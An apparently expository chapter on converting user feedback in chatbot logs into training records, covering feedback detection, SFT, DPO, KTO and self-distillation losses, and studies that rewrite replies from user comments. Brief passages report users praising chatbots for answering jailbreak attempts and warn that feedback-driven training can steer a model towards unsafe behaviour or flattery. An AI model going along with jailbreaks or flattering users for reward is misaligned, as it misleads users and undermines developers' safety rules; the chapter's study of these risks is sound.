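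Judging a whole conversation may be easier. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) describes 8,880 customer-support conversations, only 6% of which ended with a rating from the customer. GPT-4.1 estimated the customer's satisfaction in each conversation, and its estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 with customers' ratings. Its estimates averaged 2.91 over all the conversations, compared with 3.62 in the customer survey. Customers who didn't respond may have been less satisfied, but the model may also give lower ratings than customers would. A developer also can't tell from an estimate for a whole conversation which reply to fix.

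### Praise for going along with improper requests

Users also sometimes praise replies that a developer wouldn't want to encourage. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones from each of LMSYS and WildChat, and scored their toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic tool. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

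When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering improper requests it could have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS replies came from attempts to jailbreak the model, or persuade it to break its safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

LMSYS requests that led to praise averaged 0.18 on a measure of how specific, complex and realistic a request is, compared with 0.31 for random LMSYS requests. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones. This difference may be because people came to LMSYS largely to test models and to WildChat for everyday tasks.

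The researchers found these messages with their own detector, and on the hard test only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. The true difference in toxicity could therefore be larger or smaller than they measured.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies in every group and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so most negative feedback in these logs was about something other than refusals.

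### Why most detected praise can be false

A detector's precision depends heavily on how common its target is. In this invented example, a developer searches 100,000 user messages for praise, and 1.25% of them contain it, as in Jin and colleagues' figures. The detector finds 70% of the praise and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages.

| | Messages | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1,250 | 70% | 875 |
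| Everything else | 98,750 | 2% | 1,975 |

Only 875 of the 2,850 flagged messages, about 31%, are praise. Messages without praise outnumber those with it 79 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. If the same detector looked for re-attempts with feedback, which are 26.51% of messages, about 93% of its detections would be correct.

The first message of a conversation can't be praise for a reply, so skipping it doesn't miss any. In Jin and colleagues' data, 27% of messages are first messages, and skipping them removes more than a quarter of the false positives and raises precision from 31% to 38%.

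Raising the detector's threshold, the score at which it flags a message, helps more. Suppose a higher threshold finds only half of the praise but wrongly flags 0.2% of the other messages. The two thresholds divide the original 100,000 messages into three groups.

| Detector's score | Praise | Not praise | Share that is praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 625 | 198 | 76% |
| Between the thresholds | 250 | 1,777 | 12% |
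| Below both | 375 | 96,775 | 0.4% |

The middle group is the reason to allow an "unclear" label. Labelling those messages "praise" would be wrong seven times out of eight, while labelling them "not praise" would count 250 users' thanks as indifference. If they are labelled "unclear", the developer can leave them out of training or have a person read them.

Both people and models that label follow-up messages need the option to mark one as unclear. A bare "ok" can mean approval, resignation or "go on", and "thanks" can be just as ambiguous. Biswas and Lin put acknowledgements too vague to interpret in a category they excluded from their analysis of users' reactions. *WildReward* (2026) uses a "Neutral Ambiguity" class and leaves most of it out of training.

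The best threshold depends on what the labels are for. A developer choosing replies for the chatbot to imitate should set it high, because each false positive adds a reply that nobody praised to the training data. Someone looking for failures to show to human reviewers can set it lower, since the reviewers will discard the false positives.

Confidence scores are useful only if they separate good labels from bad ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their first detector to rate its own confidence from 1 to 5, and it gave a 5 to more than 96% of the feedback it found, so its ratings couldn't do this. A classifier trained for the task, like Saito and colleagues' small models, produces a probability instead, and the developer can set the threshold by comparing those probabilities with labels made by people.

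That comparison should use messages in their natural proportions. If half of the test messages were praise, the invented detector would have a precision of 97% in the test, and the developer would not know to expect 31% in real use. Recall takes more work to check, because the missed praise is scattered among 97,150 unflagged messages. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about four messages of praise.

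## Turning an annotated turn into a training record

A label such as "praise" or "points out an error" applies to one reply in a conversation. To train on it, a developer has to turn the conversation into a training record.

### The conversion, step by step

1. Cut the history just before the annotated reply. What remains is the input, since it is all the chatbot had when it wrote the reply. For the first database command, the input is the user's request alone.
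2. Leave out the user's complaint and everything after it.
3. Choose the target, the reply that the model should learn to give. If the user was pleased, the logged reply may do. If not, the developer needs a better one, either from later in the conversation or from a person or model that rewrites the poor reply.
4. Compute the loss on the target only. The loss is a number that shows how badly the model currently does on the record, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.
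5. Store the label and its source: whether it came from a button, a follow-up message or a model's guess, and who wrote the target.

Leaving the complaint out of the input trains the model to include the one-year limit in its first answer. If the input contained "you forgot the one-year limit", the same target would train the model to add a condition after a user points out that it is missing, which many models can already do.

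The target then has to make sense as a first answer, so the developer should delete any apology and anything the model could only have learned from the complaint. The one-year limit can stay because the user asked for it at the start.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built 20,281 records from WildChat in this way. GPT-4 looked for messages in which users showed dissatisfaction with a reply. Each record stores the conversation before that reply as the input, and the reply itself as the worse one. It also stores GPT-4's summary of what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers, and a better reply that GPT-4 wrote with the summary in its instructions. The researchers later used the summaries as checklists for judging whether a reply met the user's wishes.

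Jin and colleagues also put a summary of each user's long-term preferences into the input. The model can then learn to give short answers only to people who like them, but the deployed product has to supply the same kind of summary.

Their data also shows why the source field is useful. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a Llama model. A complaint in the resulting data can therefore follow a reply that the user never saw.

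For the fourth step, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual technique, completion-only masking, which sets the loss to zero on every token that the assistant didn't write. A record with several turns needs a stricter mask that covers the whole history. The chatbot's earlier replies are assistant tokens too, so completion-only masking would also train the model to reproduce them, including any the user had complained about.

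Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, question whether the loss on the input should be zero. They finetuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for input and target tokens. The usual setting, which gives input tokens zero weight, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by about 6.5% on average.

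However, choosing the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain. Even if all the settings were equally good, we would expect the usual one to come first in fewer than one of the 15 pairings. Six of the gains were above 10%, which is harder to explain by chance. But user logs provide a separate reason to keep the input's weight at zero, because any other weight trains the model to reproduce users' messages, which may contain private information.

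### Long histories and poor earlier replies

Records from real conversations can be long. The inputs in WildFeedback average 929 tokens, compared with 51 to 186 in four older preference datasets. Developers often shorten long inputs, which saves memory but may remove information the target depends on.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much history four models needed to answer later messages in real conversations. They classified 36.4% of those messages as understandable on their own. With GPT-5 as the judge, keeping only the last exchange often gave replies as good as those written with the full history, and replacing each earlier chatbot reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better ones. Deleting the entire history made replies much worse.

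These tests changed what the models read when answering, not what they trained on, but they suggest that old chatbot text is safer to cut than old user text. Suppose a user says early on that accounts under legal hold must stay, then asks for the deletion command ten messages later. If the shortened history omits the first message, nothing in the input will explain why the target response spares those accounts. The training input should also resemble what the deployed chatbot receives, so a developer whose product sends the full history shouldn't train only on shortened histories.

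Earlier replies take up space and can also cause errors in later ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for clustering code that used a method called UMAP, and three messages later wrote "use t-SNE instead". With its UMAP code still in the history, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new method and introduced a bug. Without that code, it answered correctly. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes the general point that each reply contains the chatbot's interpretation of the task at that stage, and a misinterpretation can keep influencing later replies even after the user has given enough information to correct it.

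This affects the record for the corrected database command, whose full history contains the faulty command and the complaint. Keeping them can teach the model to recover from its own mistakes, which is useful because a deployed chatbot's history will also contain its mistakes. But a target that repeats an error from an earlier reply, like the t-SNE code, would teach the model to do the same. A developer therefore has to check the target against the earlier replies, even if the user seemed satisfied.

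### Crediting the right turn

Conversion programs usually assume that a follow-up message is about the reply just before it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues make this part of their definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption but list it as a limitation, because users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer.

Praise at the end of a conversation is particularly easy to credit to the wrong message. Suppose the chatbot first asks whether "inactive" means no logins or no purchases. The user answers, receives a correct command and writes "thanks". The program credits the command, although the question made it possible. If the user writes "thanks" one message later, after the chatbot has offered further help, the program credits the offer.

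Copying the praise to every reply would label the faulty first command in the original example as good. A better rule is to attach praise to the last reply that did some of the requested work, and to store general praise such as "you've been a great help today" as a label for the whole conversation.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when the only reward comes at the end. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, studied it with customer-service agents that talked to simulated users. They started from GRPO, in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If an agent makes an error, repairs it and completes the task, GRPO gives the error the same credit as every other step.

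Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA) adds a score for each stretch of the agent's work between two user messages. The score is +1 if the user's next message confirms progress or supplies information the agent asked for, −1 if the user challenges the agent, asks for clarification or changes the goal, and 0 if the message is vague. FACA then adjusts each score by subtracting the average for all attempts at the same point and dividing by the standard deviation. If three attempts score +1 and one scores −1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the adjusted scores are about +0.58 and −1.73. FACA multiplies these by a weight of at most 0.5 before adding them to the credit from the final result, so the final result still counts for more.

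FACA raised the average success rate across nine sets of test tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In a smaller test with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain disappeared when every reaction was moved by one turn and when reactions were assigned at random, so the benefit seems to depend on attaching each reaction to the right turn.

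Most of the improvement came from telecom tasks, though. The simulated users also privately reported whether they were confirming, challenging or changing their minds. Real users don't report this, so a detector would have to predict it. *EIBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotional conversations, and also needs a simulator, which reports how upset the user is after each reply.

### Four records from one exchange

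The database conversation can yield four kinds of record. The simplest is an SFT example:

```
input:      Write a command that deletes accounts
            inactive for over a year.
target:     DELETE FROM accounts
            WHERE status = 'inactive'
            AND last_login < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year';
source:     second reply, apology removed; user wrote "thanks"
```

A preference pair adds the faulty command:

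```
input:      Write a command that deletes accounts
            inactive for over a year.
better:     DELETE FROM accounts
            WHERE status = 'inactive'
            AND last_login < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year';
worse:      DELETE FROM accounts
            WHERE status = 'inactive';
source:     thumbs-down on the worse reply; better reply
            from the next turn, apology removed
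```

If the user had clicked thumbs-down and left, the developer would have only a single reply with a bad label:

```
input:      Write a command that deletes accounts
            inactive for over a year.
reply:      DELETE FROM accounts
            WHERE status = 'inactive';
label:      bad
source:     thumbs-down
```

The last kind is a triple, which keeps the user's words and needs no label:

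```
history:    Write a command that deletes accounts
            inactive for over a year.
reply:      DELETE FROM accounts
            WHERE status = 'inactive';
follow-up:  you forgot the one-year limit
source:     conversation log
```

The follow-up has its own field and isn't part of the history, so the developer can still keep it out of the trained model's input.

| Record | When to use it | What it throws away |
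|---|---|---|
| SFT example | A reply is good enough to copy | The faulty reply and the complaint |
| Preference pair | There are two replies to the same input and one is clearly better | Why it is better, by how much, and whether it is actually good |
| Bad label | There is a click but no explanation or better reply | Which part was wrong and what would have been right |
| Triple | The follow-up is informative and the model can understand it | The click and the later turns |

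Results with single labels have been uneven. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose KTO because their good and bad replies answered different requests. They had about 15 times as many negative examples as positive ones, so they kept only the negative examples in which the user pointed out an error, then cut that set further. They applied KTO to a model they had already finetuned on praised replies, which raised that model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 4 points, depending on the judge.

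Liu and colleagues tried KTO on two other datasets of detected feedback, one from LMSYS and one from WildChat. Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn conversations, stayed almost unchanged at about 6.1. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. A second model, Mistral-7B, improved on both benchmarks, though only slightly on WildBench with the LMSYS data. Because these results are mixed, a developer who has a trustworthy better reply should use it rather than just label the original reply as bad.

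### How the losses work

All three losses below use natural logarithms. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

```
loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token j | input, earlier target tokens)
```

Here n is the number of tokens in the target, p is the probability that the model gives a token, and Σ means adding up over all n tokens. If a target had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.80. The least likely token contributes the most. In the database example, that might be "AND", if the model would normally end the command before the date condition. Averaging over all the target tokens in a dataset, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' formula, also gives long replies more influence than short ones.

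The DPO loss compares two replies to the same input:

```
loss = −log σ(β × (g − b))

g = log[p(better | input) / q(better | input)]
b = log[p(worse | input) / q(worse | input)]
```

In this formula, p is the probability of a whole reply under the model being trained, and q is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before training. The log-ratios g and b show how much more or less likely each reply has become. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference.

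Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratio is +2 for the corrected command and −1 for the faulty one. The corrected command is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the faulty one about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

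The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.55, even though the corrected command would have become less likely. A developer should therefore monitor the probability of the better reply as well as the loss.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The best model for that goal multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then divides by a total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives:

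```
reward = β × log(p/q) + β × log Z
```

Z would take a great deal of computation, because it adds up a value for every possible reply. But it depends only on the input, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one reply's reward from the other's. Both replies in a pair therefore need exactly the same input. A record would break that condition if it gave the faulty command as an answer to the request and the corrected one as an answer to the complaint.

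Pairs from rephrased requests raise the same difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that when a user rephrases a request, the old and new replies could form a preference pair if the new one is better. The developer would have to store both replies under one version of the request and check that both answer it.

Logged replies may also come from an older chatbot or another company's model, in which case the reference model might assign both replies a low probability. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that produced the replies as the reference. If that model isn't available, they first finetune a reference model on the better replies.

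KTO needs only one reply. For a downvoted reply, the loss is:

```
loss = λ − λ × σ(β × (z − r))

r = log[p(reply | input) / q(reply | input)]
```

The log-ratio r has the same meaning as in DPO, and λ sets the weight of bad examples. The reference point z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute it by pairing each input with a reply to another input in the same batch, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with 0.

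If the faulty command has a log-ratio of −1, and β is 0.1, λ is 1 and z is 1, then 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, σ(0.2) is about 0.55, and the loss is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the command had instead become more likely, with a log-ratio of +2, the loss would be about 0.52. For an upvoted reply, the formula uses r − z instead of z − r, so making the reply more likely lowers the loss.

For a downvoted reply, this loss lowers the probability of the faulty command without specifically raising that of the corrected one. The lost probability could go to any other reply, including a command that deletes every account.

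Upvoted and downvoted replies can have different values of λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 800 upvoted and 1,000 downvoted replies, each upvoted reply would count 1.25 to 1.88 times as much as a downvoted one. They suggest giving the bad examples more total weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

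Wrong labels also affect the losses differently. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders most wrongly, so a mislabelled pair can strongly influence training. In KTO, an example has less influence when its label strongly conflicts with the model's own scoring. This limits the harm from careless clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

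### Self-distillation from follow-up messages

None of these losses work on a triple, because it has neither a label nor a better reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues train on triples with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. SDPO uses the same model for both, but the teacher's input also includes the user's follow-up message.

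The program first computes the probability of each token in the logged reply, given only the history. It then adds the follow-up to the prompt, with a note that this is a future user message that should guide the answer, and scores the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new reply. The training signal for each token is the change in its log-probability:

```
A = log p(token | history, follow-up, earlier reply tokens)
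    − log p(token | history, earlier reply tokens)
```

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 to the semicolon that ends the faulty command, and the probability falls to 0.10 once the model is shown the feedback "you forgot the one-year limit". The signal is log 0.10 − log 0.40, or about −1.39, so training makes the model less likely to end the command there. If "DELETE" has a probability of 0.95 both times, its signal is 0 and training doesn't push its probability up or down, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalized the whole command.

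During the update, SDPO holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and changes the model's probabilities given the history alone. Only the teacher's input includes the follow-up, which the deployed model will not have. The full version of the loss compares the two sets of probabilities for every possible next token, so it would also capture the increase in the probability of "AND". For simplicity, the researchers used an approximation that scores only the tokens in the logged reply. The two versions give the same update on average if the model being trained wrote the reply.

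The signals looked sensible in the researchers' examples. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative values, but when the user asked for 27 × 4 instead, the values were close to zero throughout the email.

The main experiment used about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples. The researchers cut each history to its last five messages, trained four models on the triples, and compared each model with its original version.

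| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
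| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear decline was in maths and coding for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, which also had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Many of the other gains were under one point. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when a model can reliably interpret the follow-up, since a model that misunderstands a complaint will be a poor teacher. They chose the learning rate by testing several on Qwen3-4B and reused it for the other models, which may have favoured Qwen3-4B.

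WildFeedback contains conversations selected for their feedback. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, AlpacaEval rose by 1.4 points and IFEval by 0.6, while maths and coding fell by 0.6. SDPO can therefore work with a lot of irrelevant conversation, but selecting informative follow-ups still helps.

They also used SFT to train Qwen3-4B to copy the logged replies. Its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9 and its IFEval score fell to 73.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those replies, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The result is a good reason to check logged replies before using them as SFT targets, but SFT on unchecked replies is an easy baseline for SDPO to beat. Testing SDPO against DPO with corrected replies from the same conversations would show more clearly whether the triple is worth using.

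The main experiment also only approximated the intended method, because it used replies written by other models instead of having a model learn from reactions to its own. The researchers tested the intended method with simulated users. One preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and after 50 interactions the judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When that user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

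That speed is also a risk, because SDPO cannot tell a fair correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a continually trained model towards unsafe behaviour. They also show theoretically that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises whatever the user would reward, which may include flattery. SDPO also learns nothing from the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it.

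Some follow-ups show that a reply failed but not why. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that when agents use software, the feedback records what an action led to but doesn't specify what the agent should have done. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent invents a customer's identity details, looks them up and receives only "user not found". That paper's method, HINT, condenses information from the rest of the interaction into feedback on the individual turn, and gives the teacher this feedback instead of the raw later messages. On three benchmarks, HINT matched or outperformed GRPO while using one-eighth as many practice attempts.

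## Writing a better reply from the user's comment

SFT and DPO both need a good reply, and most complaints don't contain one. For example, "You forgot the one-year limit" identifies the fault in the database command but doesn't include the corrected command. Developers usually have a language model write a new version of the reply, using the original request, the faulty reply and the user's comment. This new version, called a rewrite, becomes the target in the training record.

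The instructions have to make the model answer the request rather than the complaint. Jin and colleagues told the model not to mention the feedback, not to make the reply much longer unless the user asked for that, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also told it to use only information that was available when the user made the request. Under that rule, the new command can include the one-year limit, but not a restriction to European accounts that the user mentioned only afterwards.

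Another option is to add a step between the feedback and the new reply. The prompt in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a model turn the feedback into a list of rules for answering the original request better. A person can check a rule such as "include every condition in the request" faster than a page of rewritten text, and can more easily judge whether the rule would suit other users.

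### Who writes the new reply

| Source of the new reply | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own correction or edit | The user knows what the request was for | Rare in chat, and may contain information the model never had |
| The chatbot's next reply | Already in the log | May answer only the complaint, or repeat the fault |
| A corrector trained for the job | Can be a small model | Needs human corrections to learn from |
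| A stronger model | Usually writes good replies | Might have done as well without the comment |
| The same model, given the comment | Needs no outside model | Can't use a comment it doesn't understand |

The chatbot's next reply is the easiest source of a better reply, but often a poor one. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS and WildChat in which their detector had found a complaint. They used a reward model to compare the chatbot's replies before and after the complaint. When the reward model was given both the request and the complaint, the later reply won 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat, where the chatbot was a 2023 GPT model. When it was given only the original request, the later reply won 25% of the time in LMSYS and 29% in WildChat.

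Part of that drop is expected, because a chatbot may respond to a complaint with only the changed paragraph or line of code. Such a reply makes sense in the conversation but not as an answer to the first request, so a developer may have to complete it before using it.

A chatbot can also ask the user for feedback when it seems to have made a mistake, as Hancock and colleagues' chatbot did. But users give better feedback when they have to finish the work themselves, as programmers do.

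### A trained corrector

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) described Juicer, an early system that trained a separate model to write the better replies. They used the FITS conversations, in which crowdworkers had rated and commented on the replies of research chatbots. To imitate a public product, where ratings are rare, they kept the ratings and corrections for only a random 20% of replies, though they kept all the written comments. That left 7,768 labelled replies, 1,376 of which had a better version written by a crowdworker.

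The researchers trained two models on this data. A satisfaction classifier read the conversation, a reply and the user's next message, and estimated whether the reply was good. A reply corrector with 3 billion parameters read the conversation, a bad reply and the user's comment, and wrote a better reply. It learned from the crowdworkers' corrections and from "self-corrections", places in the logs where a good chatbot reply followed a bad one.

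The classifier then labelled the other 80% of replies. For each bad one, the corrector wrote 60 candidates and the classifier picked the most promising, or dropped the example if it rejected all 60. Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply failed but don't help fix it, so the researchers measured how close each comment was in meaning to the chatbot's next reply, assuming that a chatbot can act on a useful comment. They kept about 62% of the rewrites and used them, along with the good replies, to finetune the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2.

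| Training of BlenderBot 2 | Good replies | Overall rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| Juicer | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| Juicer with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |

DIRECTOR, which also learns from the bad replies, brought Juicer close to the 47.0% that the researchers achieved with all the hidden labels restored. When Juicer was used without DIRECTOR, crowdworkers approved of more replies but didn't rate the conversations any higher.

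The comments helped the corrector modestly. Its score for word overlap with human-written corrections was 20.2 with the comment and 18.4 without it. Adding self-corrections to its training data helped more, raising the score from 16.2 to 20.2. But self-correction was easy in FITS because the crowdworker had already supplied a correction before the chatbot's next reply, so self-corrections in ordinary logs would be weaker.

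How much the rewrites improved the finished chatbot is also uncertain. Leaving them out lowered its word overlap from 16.2 to 15.8 on one test set and from 18.5 to 17.9 on another with new topics. Crowdworkers didn't evaluate the version without them, so the rise from 33.2% to 41.9% combines the effects of the rewrites, the human corrections and the extra good replies.

Juicer also depended on users explaining what was wrong. In FITS, users commented on every bad reply, and the classifier's accuracy, averaged over good and bad replies, was about 95%. On 923 replies from BlenderBot 3's public website, where users could say anything next, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

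### A stronger model with a summary of the user's wishes

WildFeedback replaced the trained corrector with GPT-4, which wrote each better reply from its summary of what the user wanted. WildFeedback started from 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, about an eighth of which contained feedback. Because some of the users' wishes could be harmful, the researchers added the instruction "The response should be safe".

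The researchers also made a second version of the data for each of three smaller models, Phi 3, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2, in which the model to be trained wrote both replies, one with the summary and one without. The smaller models were worse than GPT-4 at following a summary. In a sample of 500 pairs, the replies written with the summary matched the user's wishes more than 70% of the time for GPT-4 but only about 50% for the smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs in which that reply didn't match, which reduced the 20,281 pairs to between 9,194 and 11,509.

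They finetuned each model with SFT on the better replies and then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose requests come from existing instruction collections. GPT-4 or the smaller model wrote new replies to those requests, and GPT-4 chose the better ones using its own judgment. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

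| Training data | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's replies | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4's replies | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own replies | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| WildFeedback, the model's own replies | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by only about two points. Both datasets improved the models by much more than that, so most of the gain didn't require user feedback. The two datasets also contain different requests, so WildFeedback's lead could come from its summaries of users' wishes or from training on what real people ask.

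The lead was clearer on 540 held-out WildChat requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. LLaMA 3 trained on GPT-4's WildFeedback replies beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. The win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4 also received a checklist of the user's wishes. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often chose replies written without regard to those wishes, even though it had summarized them itself. People agreed with GPT-4's checklist-guided choices 57% of the time and with each other 63% of the time.

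### The same model, given the comment

Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own replies based on WildChat users' follow-up messages, without using the stronger model. They then trained the same model with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

The same model summarized each user's preferences in up to five points, and these summaries went into the training input. The researchers selected English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations, because shorter histories reveal little about a person and many longer ones come from programs. The final data covered 1,268 users. A dataset of the same size from only 10 users gave worse results.

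Two filters removed poor pairs. The first discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original reply on a reward model that also saw the user's summary. The second removed pairs whose original reply was short or scored very low, and pairs whose rewrite scored much higher than the original. The reasoning was that these patterns often point to an unclear request, but a clear request with a short, wrong answer can also produce them. For example, the second filter would remove the pair with the faulty database command because the original reply was short, even if the correction was good.

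For the main baseline, the model wrote a new answer to each request without seeing its earlier reply or the user's comment. The researchers tested the trained models on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read a summary of each user's preferences and chose between the trained model's reply and ChatGPT's original reply.

| Training of Llama | Wins against ChatGPT's original reply | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
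|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Fresh answers | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using the comment | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Fresh answers account for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained against ChatGPT (about 70%) and almost all of the gain on the two general benchmarks. The comments mainly helped the model satisfy particular users. When the models also received the user's summary during the test, the rewrites' lead over fresh answers grew from 5.7 to 7.6 points.

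The filters mattered even more than the comments. Without the filters, training on the rewrites improved Llama by only 2.5 points on the user test and 3.3 on the general benchmarks. Many of the follow-up messages were probably further questions, like the one about hoods and social classes, rather than complaints. Adding the answer to such a question to the previous reply makes that reply longer without correcting anything.

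Even a genuine complaint may leave out the main problem. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, 1,058 people chatted with language models and privately noted their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies. One person preparing for a trip thought the chatbot's checklist was generic and left out the conference they were going to, but asked only for a more structured breakdown. A rewrite based on that message would add structure but still leave out the conference. *ThoughtTrace* reports that using the private notes to guide rewrites raised the win rate by 25.6%. An ordinary product doesn't have such notes, although a feedback form could ask for them.

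### From comments to better reasoning

Jin and colleagues also tested whether comments could improve reasoning. They found no public dataset of real users discussing difficult problems, so they simulated one. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out the first bad step, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but didn't explain how to fix it. Llama revised each solution and was then trained with DPO to prefer the revision.

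| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (maths) | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Average | 26.5% | 31.8% |

The gains extended to science and general questions, although the training problems were all in maths. These tests have known answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the improvement. But the only reported comparison is with the original Llama, and training on fresh solutions to the same problems might have helped as well. The comments were also unusually accurate because they came from people who had checked every step, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help with a proof often can't say where it goes wrong.

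### The user's own final version

Programmers who use code completion correct the model's work without being asked to comment on it. The model suggests code at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it, changes it or types something else. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used what programmers finally wrote as the training target. They worked with Tencent Cloud's completion tool, which had more than 10,000 daily users who averaged 273 requests each a day.

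When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two blocks as the programmer works. When the programmer moves to another file or changes either block, Echo takes the code between them as the final version.

By then, the programmer may have written several further functions, far more code than a useful suggestion would contain. A language model therefore cuts the code back to the next logical unit, such as a line or a function call. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and personal information. The researchers also kept some examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, about one for every ten with code. With more of them, the model became too reluctant to make suggestions.

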